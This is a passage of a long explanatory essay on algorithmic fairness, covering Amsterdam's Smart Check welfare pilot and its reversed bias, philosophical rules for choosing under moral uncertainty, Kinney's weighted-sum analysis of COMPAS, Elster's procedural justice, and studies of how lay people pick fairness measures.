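The program was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, a reversal of the earlier gap. Lighthouse Reports also found that the program led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

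The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It says its final evaluation found that the program seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It is hard to say which account of the program's performance is right because, as Lighthouse Reports notes, the program fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

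### Why the results reversed

Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A program trained on such data will greatly overestimate how many applications are faulty. Suppose it flags 30% of people who have nothing to investigate. Among 1,000 applicants, that is 150 people if half have nothing to investigate, but 279 if 93% do. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

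A change in base rates can make equal false positive shares unequal. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that equal error rates stay equal after such a change, provided that faulty applications in each group still look like earlier faulty ones and sound applications like earlier sound ones. Measures that depend on the base rate can change, including false positive share, which equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people with nothing to investigate.

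But this drift should have made non-Dutch applicants worse off, and in the pilot Dutch applicants were worse off. Suppose the corrected program wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group during testing. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, its false positive rates would have been 37% and 28%. If both base rates then fell to 7% and the false positive rates stayed the same, the program would have wrongly flagged 35% of all non-Dutch applicants and 26% of all Dutch ones. Unless faulty applications remained much more common among non-Dutch applicants, something else must have changed too.

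The subjective labels may partly explain why women and Dutch people had more false positives, both in the pilot and in the caseworkers' own process. If staff were less likely to find fault with these groups' applications, more of the flags on those applications would count as mistakes, whether the model or a caseworker had raised them. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the first model showed the opposite pattern.

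Chance may also have played a part, because the pilot was short. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the program wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is 22% more women than men, but a program that treated both identically would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged three times as many people, the same percentage difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The city was therefore not necessarily being evasive when it found the bias analysis inconclusive.

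### Mistakes about values and mistakes about facts

The pilot's main surprises were factual. The designers didn't know how the program would behave when faulty applications were much rarer, how consistently staff applied the label, or whether a correction that worked on old cases would work on new ones. More data could have helped with all three, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

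More testing could not have settled whether the city should protect groups or applicants who had done nothing wrong, or whether parents deserved the same attention as migrants. It also could not have settled whether the Participation Council was right that screening everyone to find a few irregularities is disproportionate. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the project's many protocols had obscured political questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. The city told council members about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

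The labels involved both kinds of mistake. Whether two employees would classify the same application the same way is a factual question. The labels also depended on how serious an error must be to justify a home visit. This is a question of values, and the city had left much of it to whoever handled each case.

### Whether stopping was a failure

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

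The testing arguably worked. The city found out that its program didn't meet the standard because it had written the standard down and kept checking against it. It stopped after about 1,600 applications, whereas the child care scandal lasted six years. The result shows that the designers couldn't predict from old cases whether a program would meet the standard. It doesn't show that equal false positive share was the wrong standard.

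The Participation Council's members could answer that they had warned of discrimination more than a year earlier, and that people had to undergo real investigations before the city agreed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. But the council had not predicted bias against Dutch people, and nobody would have known about that bias without a test.

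The weakest part of the city's advance specification was what to do with the result of the fairness measure. The handbook advises designers to agree with stakeholders on how large a gap counts as bias, but says there is no widely accepted way to do this. The city eventually stopped because it couldn't be certain there was no unintended discrimination. No pilot could have met that condition, because a larger sample makes a hidden gap less likely but can't rule it out, and there are always more groups to check.

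The caseworkers couldn't have met the standard either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that cancelling it meant returning to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. The city could have required the program to be less biased than the caseworkers, but testing that would have meant keeping both running side by side. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

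## Choosing when unsure which standard is right

Amsterdam could not have determined through more testing whether to protect groups or individual applicants. Officials who are unsure which standard is right still have to choose a policy, and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so.

Suppose an employment agency has more applicants than training places. Under standard 1, the best policy is the one with the most total benefit. Under standard 2, gains to the jobseekers with the worst prospects matter much more than other gains. The officials think standard 1 is 60% likely to be correct and standard 2 is 40% likely. Policy A gives the places to whoever would gain most, and policy B reserves some for people with the worst prospects. The scores show how much better each policy is than the worst one the agency would consider.

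| | Standard 1 (60%) | Standard 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 |
| Policy B | 7 | 7 |

### Three rules

The simplest rule is to follow the most probable standard, which means choosing A.

Another is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option by a given standard, and its expected value is the average across standards, weighted by their probabilities:

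A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7

This rule picks B. So does maximin, a more cautious rule that picks the option whose worst result is best. A could be worth 0, but B is worth 7 whichever standard is correct.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend expected choiceworthiness as the default and object that the first rule depends on how people count standards. Suppose the officials notice that "total benefit" could mean benefit over five years or over a lifetime, and think each version 30% likely. A is better under both versions, but standard 2 is now the most probable at 40%, so following the rule now means choosing B, even though nothing about the policies or the jobseekers has changed.

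The officials could instead choose the policy most likely to be right. That is A, however they divide the standards, but this rule still ignores how much is at stake. Suppose there is also a policy C, which scores 0 by standard 1 and 10 by standard 2. B is then certain to be second best, so neither rule would choose it, even though it is the only policy that doesn't risk complete failure. Jill, the doctor, prescribed the safe but imperfect drug for the same kind of reason.

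According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan Gustafsson defended following the most probable theory but gave up that view in 2022. He found that it could recommend a series of choices that was worse in expectation, by every theory the person choosing took seriously, than another available series.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that we should treat moral and empirical uncertainty the same way. Their example is Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know if her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a matter of fact, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral question. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. The standard way to handle uncertain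 facts is to weight outcomes by their probabilities, so they conclude that we should handle uncertain standards that way too.

### What a point is worth

The calculation assumes that a point by standard 2 is worth as much as a point by standard 1. If standard 2's scale shrinks tenfold, B scores only 0.7 by that standard, and its expected value falls:

A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 4.48

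A is now the better choice. With these probabilities, B is better only if one point on standard 2 is worth more than about 0.64 points on standard 1.

It is hard to see what could settle that number. Suppose standard 2 gives gains to the worst-off jobseekers ten times the weight of other gains. Compared with standard 1, this might mean that their gains matter ten times as much and everyone else's matter the same, or that their gains matter the same and everyone else's matter a tenth as much. Both versions rank every policy in the same order, but the differences between policies are ten times larger in the first. The officials should choose B if they have the first version in mind and A if they have the second.

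MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity about killing and letting die. Someone who decides there is no moral difference between them might conclude either that letting a person die is as bad as we thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as we thought letting die was.

Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and some think it can't be solved. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons seem obvious. If two people agree about the value of human welfare but only one thinks animals matter, it is natural to say that saving a human life is worth the same on both views. This helps when two standards share a part that can serve as a common unit. The agency's officials have two candidates for that unit and would have to work out which one they meant.

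The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed scaling the scores so that the gap between the best and worst available policies is the same size by every standard. If only A and B are available, the policy that ranks higher by a given standard scores 1 and the other scores 0, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But if C is also available, B scores 0.7 by both standards and beats A. Adding C, which the agency wouldn't choose, therefore reverses its choice between A and B. For standards that have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the spread of scores across all possible options, not just the available ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requires deciding how much weight to give each of infinitely many options, and there may be no principled way to do that.

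To use maximin, the officials would have to know how good a policy is by one standard compared with how good it is by another, not only how large the differences are. If we add 20 to both of standard 2's scores, the difference between them stays the same, and B still has the higher expected choiceworthiness, 15 to 14. But the worst result is now 10 under A and 7 under B, so maximin switches to A.

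Some standards only rank policies, without saying how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, a voting method. In a simple version, a policy gets a point under each standard for every policy it beats, and the points are weighted by the probability that the standard is right. A gets 1.2 points, B gets 1 and C gets 0.8. A wins because the rankings don't record that B is a fairly close second by both standards, while A is far behind the other two by standard 2.

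### When an unlikely standard takes over

Suppose the officials also give a 1% probability to standard 3, under which reserving places for people with poor prospects gravely insults them. B scores −1,000 by this standard and A scores 0. The officials reduce the other two probabilities to 59.4% and 39.6% so that the total stays at 100%, and get 5.94 for A and −3.07 for B. A standard they are 99% sure is wrong now determines their choice. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. If the insult counted as infinitely bad, any probability above zero would have the same effect.

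*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under its definition, expected choiceworthiness is as vulnerable to this problem as a rule can be. It notes that maximin is also extremely vulnerable, because it ignores probabilities. It proposes instead comparing the policies by their median scores or by a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme scores at each end before averaging.

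In the agency's case, these alternatives disagree. The median score is 10 for A and 7 for B, which favours A. The median removes the influence of standard 3, but also that of standard 2, because standard 1 has more than half of the probability. A mean that discards 1% of the probability at each end gives about 5.96 for A and 7 for B, which restores the original choice of B. But the officials have to decide how much to discard, and a real 1% chance of doing something terrible may be a good reason not to do it.

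MacAskill and colleagues reply that a tiny chance of an enormous outcome causes the same trouble when only facts are uncertain, so a solution for that case should also work here. They may be right, but they admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one. Meanwhile, officials can at least check where the −1,000 came from. They may have started with a vague sense that the insult would be serious and picked a large number to represent it.

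### Kinney's argument for a weighted sum

A court that wants its risk scores to be both accurate and fair needs to know how to combine the two standards, which is a different problem from being unsure which one is correct. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that the court should use a weighted sum. His argument relies on a theorem about combining people's interests that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

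Kinney gives each measure of accuracy or fairness a utility function, which represents how much a given result on that measure is worth to the person choosing. Since nobody knows the results beforehand, the person is choosing between lotteries over possible results. Kinney assumes that they rank lotteries by expected utility, both on each measure and overall. He then adds a condition, D: if two lotteries have the same expected utility on every measure, they are equally good overall. From these assumptions it follows that

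overall value = α + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where each u is the utility of the result on one measure, each w is that measure's weight, and α is a constant.

Suppose one program is certain to have a utility of 5 for accuracy and 5 for fairness. Another has an even chance of 10 for accuracy and 0 for fairness, or the reverse. Both have an expected utility of 5 on each measure, so by D they are equally good. The value of getting 5 and 5 must therefore be exactly halfway between the values of the two extremes. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of results. Only a weighted sum plus a constant always gives the right average, so the formula can't include a bonus for balanced results.

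Kinney applies this to 7,212 predictions from the COMPAS data behind ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe. He converts each score from 1 to 10 into a probability of reoffending, so a 4 becomes 40%. He measures accuracy with the Brier score and the logarithmic score, for which the best possible result is 0. COMPAS gets −0.459 and −0.740, respectively. For fairness, he compares the average predicted risk of people who didn't reoffend. It was nearly 44% for those who were Black and 29% for those who weren't, which gives a result of −0.145.

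To turn these results into utilities, Kinney first divides 1 by the size of each. This gives 6.90 for fairness, 2.18 for the Brier score and 1.35 for the logarithmic score. With positive weights that add up to 1, COMPAS gets its highest overall value when all the weight is on fairness. Kinney finds this strange for a program known for its unfairness. He suggests COMPAS may be even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or that the utility function should penalize unfairness more. When he takes the natural logarithm of the fairness utility, it falls to 1.93, and COMPAS does best with all the weight on the Brier score.

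The first result comes from the scale, much as the agency's choice did, so it doesn't show that people who care about fairness should like COMPAS. Kinney says the overall value is mainly useful for comparing programs, but the scale affects those comparisons too. A rival program might reduce the fairness gap to 0.10 but have a worse Brier score of −0.50. If we ignore the logarithmic score, Kinney's first utility function favours this rival when fairness has more than about 5% of the weight, while his second favours it only above about 32%. A committee that agreed to give fairness 20% of the weight would still need to choose a utility function to decide between the programs.

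The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and D doesn't even require them to be positive. Kinney thinks people should decide the weights and the shape of the utility functions by deliberation, and that only the form of the sum should be beyond debate. He acknowledges that this depends on D. Under a different condition, that a lottery is better overall if it is better on every measure, the overall value needn't be a weighted sum.

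### Judging before or after the result is known

D is a version of ex ante Pareto, a principle that judges options by what each party can expect before anyone knows the result. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that this principle can lead us to choose something we know we would reject if we had all the facts.

In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first will leave both with moderately poor sight (a utility of 0.8 each). The second will give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other with very poor sight (0.65). Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine gives each an expected utility of 0.825. A guardian who cared only about one child would choose the second medicine.

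But Teresa cares about whoever ends up worst off. If she knew whether Adam or Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the first medicine for the other's sake. Because she would choose it either way, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, without knowing who will be lucky.

Kinney accepts that this objection is powerful when the utilities are real people's well-being, because one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. But in his argument, each utility belongs to an imaginary agent who cares about only one measure. Such an agent would be "viciously myopic", and nobody is wronged if it does badly.

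A bad result on the fairness measure falls on real defendants, whom a court can wrong even though it can't wrong a Brier score. They would have no reason to be consoled by an excellent result for accuracy. The objection holds even if no one is wronged, because a court that would always prefer two acceptable results to one excellent and one terrible result has Teresa's reason to choose the safer program. Kinney could accommodate this preference, because he allows utility functions that depend on several measures at once, including one that rewards balance. But then the formula permits almost any way of combining the original measures, and the theorem gives the court very little guidance.

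### Whether the agency's doubts matter

Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty changes what anyone ought to do. They would say that if standard 1 is correct, the agency ought to choose A even if its officials are sure standard 2 is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments for this view by Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman. Weatherson thinks people who adjust their actions to their moral doubts care about doing the right thing, whatever it is, when they should care about the people affected, here the jobseekers. Harman argues that if what we ought to do depended on our moral beliefs, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't.

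Harman is right that sincere officials can still treat someone unjustly, but telling officials to follow the correct standard doesn't help them if they don't know which one it is. They may hesitate over standard 2 because they care about the jobseekers with the worst prospects and don't know how much priority to give them, rather than because they are obsessed with their own virtue.

Weatherson also points out that the officials may be unsure which rule for uncertainty is correct, then be unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on without end. Andrew Sepielli replies that taking more of our doubts into account can still be better, even if we can't include them all. In practice, officials might look for a policy that does well under several rules. B does well under expected choiceworthiness and maximin, but only if the agency's original scale is right.

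### One agency's doubts and many people's convictions

The 60% and 40% could also be the shares of citizens who believe in standard 1 and standard 2. Szabo and colleagues interpret the probabilities this way, as the support that each theory has in society. The arithmetic is the same, but support from 60% of citizens doesn't make a standard 60% likely to be correct.

Nobody loses when an official averages over her own doubts, but citizens can lose when the agency averages over their disagreements. With standard 2 on the smaller scale, the average favours A, which is the worst policy by the standard that 40% of citizens hold. If the agency makes ten similar decisions with the same numbers, it will choose against them all ten times. They can reasonably object that a fair way of handling disagreement would sometimes choose the policy they prefer. On the original scale, the majority can object,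 because the average favours B although 60% of citizens think A is better.

Kinney's reply to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doesn't help here, because it relied on his single-minded agents being imaginary, and these citizens are real. Averaging also gives them a reason to exaggerate. A citizen who rates the policy she dislikes at −1,000 instead of 0 can have the same effect on the result as standard 3 did, and the agency can't check whether she is exaggerating.

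### Waiting, trials and lotteries

The agency could try to find out more about which standard is right before it chooses. MacAskill and colleagues calculate what this is worth in the same way as economists calculate the value of a weather forecast. If the officials could learn the answer, they would choose A if standard 1 were correct and B if standard 2 were, with an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8

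The best they can do without the answer is 7, so the answer is worth 1.8. On the smaller scale it is worth only 0.28, because they have less to lose by getting standard 2 wrong. Information that wouldn't change their choice is worth nothing.

These calculations can justify a lot of inquiry. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a foundation is 99% sure that freeing hens from cages has no value, but sees a 1% chance that it matters a great deal. The foundation should be willing to spend about 27% of its budget to learn the truth before choosing between hens and malaria nets. However, the agency can't buy certainty about morality. Paying for arguments, discussions with jobseekers, or a closer look at difficult cases might leave the officials as unsure as before.

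Delay also has a downside. Suppose the training programme lasts five years, doing nothing scores 0 each year by both standards, and a year of inquiry would show which standard is right.

| | Expected total over five years |
|---|---|
| Choose B now and keep it | 35.0 |
| Do nothing for a year, then choose | 35.2 |
| Use B for a year, then choose | 42.2 |

Waiting is barely better than never asking the question, and if the inquiry fails and the agency falls back on B, waiting gives only 28. Starting with B while the inquiry continues is much better than either. This supports Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's advice to act on a provisional rule while suspending judgement. It also matters who is harmed by waiting. Someone who needs training during a year of reflection may lose her home before the places open, while the officials are still paid.

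A trial works best if the agency can easily reverse it. The agency could use A in some offices and B in others to learn who completes the training and who finds work. Seeing these results may also help officials decide how much they care about each one, as Lindblom would expect. But if the agency later abandons a policy, a jobseeker who was refused under it has still lost her place unless the agency lets her apply again.

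The officials could also choose by lottery. If they used A with a probability of 60% and B with a probability of 40%, the expected value would be 6.4, which is worse than choosing B. A lottery can never have a higher expected value than the best policy. But it would give citizens on each side a chance of getting their way in proportion to their numbers, which averaging doesn't do.

Alternatively, the agency could draw lots among jobseekers. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish two reasons for thinking equal chances fair, but don't choose between them. On one view, a lottery is useful only because it prevents favouritism, so the agency would have little need for one if its program already applied the same rule to everyone. On the other, a chance is itself worth sharing, so a person who loses a fair draw has still received part of what she was owed.

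A familiar objection to the second view is that it would require the agency to keep drawing forever. Once the draw has picked a winner, the chances are unequal again, so fairness seems to require another draw. *Assessing risky social situations*, a 2010 paper by Fleurbaey, mentions Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal's reply that what matters is the chance people had at the relevant time, so one fair draw is enough.

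Lots make most sense where the two standards disagree about who should come first. If one jobseeker would gain more from training and also has worse prospects than another, both standards favour her, and a draw might give her place to someone with a weaker claim. The agency could give places to such people first and draw lots among the rest. It would still have to decide how large a difference in benefit or prospects is enough to give someone a place without a draw.

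## Relying on a fair procedure when the fair outcome is unknown

An employment agency that draws lots for its training places gives up on finding the best outcome and relies on the fairness of the draw. The social theorist Jon Elster recommends a similar approach to public decisions. He argues that if we can't tell which policy will turn out well, we should concentrate on removing known causes of bad decisions.

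### Elster's argument

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, trace this argument through two of Elster's books. In *Local Justice* (1992), Elster described how schemes for admitting students, drafting soldiers and laying off workers create incentives that upset their designers' plans. He thought it naive to believe that anyone could adjust a scheme to fully account for these effects.

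In *Securities Against Misrule* (2013), Elster doubts that even people who agree on what a good outcome would be can know which policy will bring it about. Nobody can foresee all the ways people will respond to a policy. Experts often disagree about what causes what, so an official who already favours a policy can "shop around" for a model that supports it, then present the policy as the model's conclusion. For example, a minister who wants to cut a benefit might find one model in which claimants respond by finding work and another in which they fall into debt. If the data fit both, the minister can pick the first and say that the evidence required the cut.

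The result may also be hard to check afterwards. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that a lender can wait decades to learn whether a borrower defaults.

Elster therefore judges a policy by the procedure that produced it. A procedure is better if it does more to remove known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice, self-interest and common errors of reasoning. Once we have removed what we can, we should "let the chips fall where they may". A welfare office could follow this advice without predicting the effects of its decisions, by hiding applicants' names from caseworkers, assigning files at random, and barring officials from handling their relatives' claims.

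Elster calls his view impure, in contrast to Rawls's pure procedural justice, where any result of a fair procedure is fair. He accepts that a procedure with no known obstacles can still produce a bad result, which someone may then have to overturn.

A computer program has no relatives and doesn't get tired, so it avoids some of these obstacles. But people choose its label and its training data, and prejudice or self-interest can affect those choices. Fazelpour and colleagues credit Elster for looking at every stage of a decision, whereas debates about fairness measures often consider only the final scores. A review of every stage could have caught the hospital program that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, because reviewers would have asked who chose that label and why.

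### Whether a procedure can do without a view of the outcome

Fazelpour and colleagues think that Elster relies on judgements about outcomes more than he admits. Someone has to decide when to overturn a procedure's result, and nobody can do that without judging the result. Suppose a welfare office refuses every applicant from one street, even though its caseworkers followed all the rules. A supervisor who steps in must think something is wrong with those refusals.

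This objection has limited force against Elster's argument, as Fazelpour and colleagues partly concede. Recognizing that a result is badly wrong takes much less knowledge than designing a policy that will produce the best one. Elster can therefore let supervisors react to disasters and still doubt that they can fine-tune a policy in advance.

The other objection, which Felix Gerlsbeck also raised in a 2014 review, is that calling something an obstacle assumes a view of what a good decision is. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. This habit is an obstacle only if good decisions depend on accurate estimates. A procedure that corrects for it therefore aims at a certain kind of outcome, even if nobody has stated that aim.

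How serious this is depends on the obstacle. People who disagree about who deserves a benefit can still agree that caseworkers shouldn't take bribes, or let tiredness lead them to approve a claim in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon. They may disagree about a caseworker who is lenient with single parents. Someone who thinks benefits should follow need may see her sympathy as good judgement, while someone who wants the same conditions for everyone will call it favouritism. If the office trains her to stop, it has taken a side. Elster's method works well against faults that every side has reason to remove, but the office can't use it to decide which side is right.

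### Judging the whole path of change

Fazelpour and colleagues propose judging the whole path of change a policy produces, not just the procedure or the final state. They discuss the path's timing, its robustness, and how people represent it.

The timing of improvements matters because people are affected at every stage. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people a month. Plan A would cut this to 40 immediately. Plan B would leave the system alone for two years while the office collects better data, then cut the number to 10. After six years, each plan would have produced 2,880 wrongful refusals, and from then on plan B would have the lower total. But under plan B, the people the office wrongly refused in the first two years would have suffered for the benefit of later applicants. Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general rule for deciding when this is acceptable, because it depends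 on what each generation is entitled to.

They also deny that we can judge a path simply by adding up the good and bad at each moment. The office could revise plan A as it learned more, so the plan is worth more if it produces useful information. Doctors accept a similar trade-off when they run a clinical trial, in which some patients may get a worse treatment so that later patients can get a better one.

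A robust policy works under many different conditions. Fazelpour and colleagues think we have moral as well as practical reasons to prefer robust policies, even if they lead to slightly less ideal results. A hiring rule, for instance, is a fragile way to pursue equality if it works only when nearly every employer complies.

However, planning for other people's behaviour can mean going along with their wrongdoing. In one example from Fazelpour and colleagues, an employer in a highly racist society is filling a customer-facing job. The better-qualified applicant belongs to a minority, and the customers' racism will make it harder for her to do the job. If the employer's algorithm ignores this, it will overestimate her chances of success. If it ranks the other applicant higher, the employer is going along with the racism. Fazelpour and colleagues don't resolve the dilemma.

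They use "representation" to mean the choice of what to include when describing or modeling a path. For example, a lender's model that records only defaults will count a borrower who repaid by going without heating as a success. They want people with varied perspectives to help make these choices, because the choices depend on values. One way to do this is participatory design, in which the people who will live with a system help shape it.

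Elster could reply that judging robustness requires the causal knowledge he says we lack. Fazelpour and colleagues answer that even a simplified model can show what to watch for while a policy is running. That is a good answer when the aim is to spot a fragile policy, but it doesn't help much in choosing between plans A and B. That choice depends on how large the improvement will be, how soon it will come, and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. People will disagree about how to weigh losses against gains even if they agree on the forecasts, so somebody needs the authority to decide.

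### Asking people to choose a standard

The people a system affects have an obvious claim to a say in its fairness standard. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without AI expertise could make the choices that engineers usually make for them. Each of 30 participants spent nearly two hours with a program that rated loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks. They chose which characteristics the program shouldn't discriminate on, picked a fairness measure for each, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept. Four cared about what information the program used rather than its results, so the researchers analysed the choices of the other 26.

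These participants worried about much more than legally protected characteristics. Experts who use this dataset usually check gender, age and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. At least 20 participants chose each of these, but 15 also chose whether the applicant had a telephone, and 12 chose the number of dependants.

Twenty of the 26 participants used different fairness measures for different characteristics. The most popular was counterfactual fairness, which here meant that the program's answer shouldn't change if only one fact about an applicant, such as her age, changed. Participants often invented their own measures, usually by combining existing ones. Nobody chose statistical parity, although experts use it often.

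The participants also set stricter limits than experts, who commonly allow departures of 10% or 20%. On average, they accepted a departure of 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign and other workers. But they disagreed on the figures, with limits for combined measures ranging from 0.5% to 40%.

A strict limit on counterfactual fairness may achieve less than these participants hoped. A program that gives age almost no weight will pass the test easily, but it could still refuse young people far more often because they have shorter credit histories. The participants' combined measures may also be impossible to satisfy, and the researchers' software couldn't test them. The results show that people can give reasons for their choices after an hour or two of explanation, though almost all the participants had university degrees and most were under 30.

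### What happened when people had to agree

Those participants worked alone, so the study can't show whether discussion would have brought them closer together. The same researchers had tested this in *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), where 18 people chose their preferred measures individually and then met in three teams to agree on a standard for a credit program.

Participants mostly argued over counterfactual fairness versus conditional statistical parity. Conditional statistical parity requires each group to have the same approval rate among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as having similar jobs or savings. One participant objected that age can affect someone's job and credit history, so comparing only people with similar histories may hide a bias.

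One team narrowed its list of fairness measures by majority vote until its members were split three against three. A supporter of counterfactual fairness objected that group measures could favour one of two applicants with the same income because of her group. An opponent thought it would be selfish to consider only individuals. The team agreed to use conditional statistical parity for the program as a whole, and counterfactual fairness to review the case of anyone who complained.

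In another team, all the members explained their choices, but none changed their mind. A vote failed because they would accept only a unanimous result. They ended the disagreement by combining conditional statistical parity with two measures of individual fairness. The remaining team held a debate, which a few members dominated, and decided to apply counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

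Deliberation therefore produced agreement within each team, but two teams put groups first and the third put individuals first. Every team agreed by keeping measures that both sides wanted. No team had to apply its compromise to a program that couldn't satisfy all of those measures, which would have revived the disagreement. If a bank recruited a panel of customers, the standard they chose could depend on who was on the panel and whether they voted or debated.

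### How the question affects the choice

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether ethical guidance changes which measure people choose. They asked 109 people with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to imagine an employment agency that offers job coaching. The agency's program predicts who would find a job after coaching and gives them a place. In the invented data, 69% of white jobseekers got coaching and found a job, compared with 46% of Black jobseekers.

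Participants without guidance chose directly from four ways of comparing the two groups. The others first decided which jobseekers benefit from coaching, and then whether everyone deserves the same benefit or only people who would find a job. Their two answers determined the measure. The published figures imply these choices:

| What to compare between the groups | Without guidance | With guidance |
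|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that are correct | 19 | 6 |
| Share who get coaching | 14 | 8 |
| Share who get coaching, among people who would find a job | 17 | 31 |
| Share who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 54 | 55 |

Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance helps people to make more informed decisions, but their questions favoured one measure. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to the comparison among people who would find a job, so anyone answering at random would have reached that comparison half the time. Only 31 of 55 participants (56%) reached it. Kandul and colleagues report that the guided choices didn't differ significantly from random ones, although participants with firm but evenly divided views could have produced the same pattern.

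The guidance did not significantly affect how fair people thought the agency's decisions were. The size of the gap they had calculated seemed to matter more. Everyone judged the same decisions, but people who compared the share of correct predictions found a gap of five percentage points and gave an average fairness rating of 4.2 out of 7. People who compared the share who got coaching and found a job saw a gap of 23 points and gave an average rating of 2.5. People who already thought the decisions fair may have preferred different measures, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the difference. Still, an agency that wanted to look fair would have a reason to steer people towards a measure with a small gap, and Kandul and colleagues warn that others could use such guidance to manipulate people.

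People also seem to care about why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how people judge a program when groups have different base rates. They thought base rates would confuse people, so they described differences in accuracy instead. In one question, a program trained only on patients of Race A detects cancer with 88% accuracy, and one trained only on patients of Race B detects it with 78% accuracy. Respondents rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with the original 88% and 78%.

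Respondents preferred equal accuracy in the final system when the separate programs were equally accurate, but when the programs differed in accuracy, they tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairest. They rated it slightly above the system that was 88% accurate for both races, which would have helped Race B without harming Race A, though the evidence for this was weaker. Their preference for keeping the difference was less clear when the race with the more accurate program also had more training data, perhaps because they suspected that a lack of data had caused the gap.

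Tong and colleagues argue that fairness measures that always require equality can conflict with what people think is fair. That may be true, but their sample is weak evidence of public opinion. They recruited mainly through university mailing lists, student housing and data science groups. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 194 finished it, and the researchers excluded 109 of them for answering too quickly, too uniformly or inconsistently. The study also doesn't show how people would react to differences in base rates, because the survey didn't mention any.

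### Whether other people can speak for claimants

A national survey can reach many more people than a workshop, but most of them may never experience the decisions it asks about. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) ran three surveys totalling 3,249 people to find out how much this lack of experience matters.

In the first study, 987 Americans considered an AI program that would handle benefit applications one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applicants. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, participants said who should handle the application, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About a fifth of the participants were claiming benefits. Some participants answered for themselves,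 and others tried to answer as someone in the opposite situation would, with claimants answering as non-claimants and vice versa.

Claimants' answers were 5.9 points lower on average than non-claimants'. Since claimants were only a fifth of the sample, the overall average was about one point below the non-claimants' average but nearly five points above the claimants'. A government that relied on the overall average would mostly be following the preferences of non-claimants.

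When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, they overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. The second survey, of 1,462 people in Britain, included nearly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants and paid participants for accurate guesses. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, while claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could have been chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, were not detectably better at guessing.

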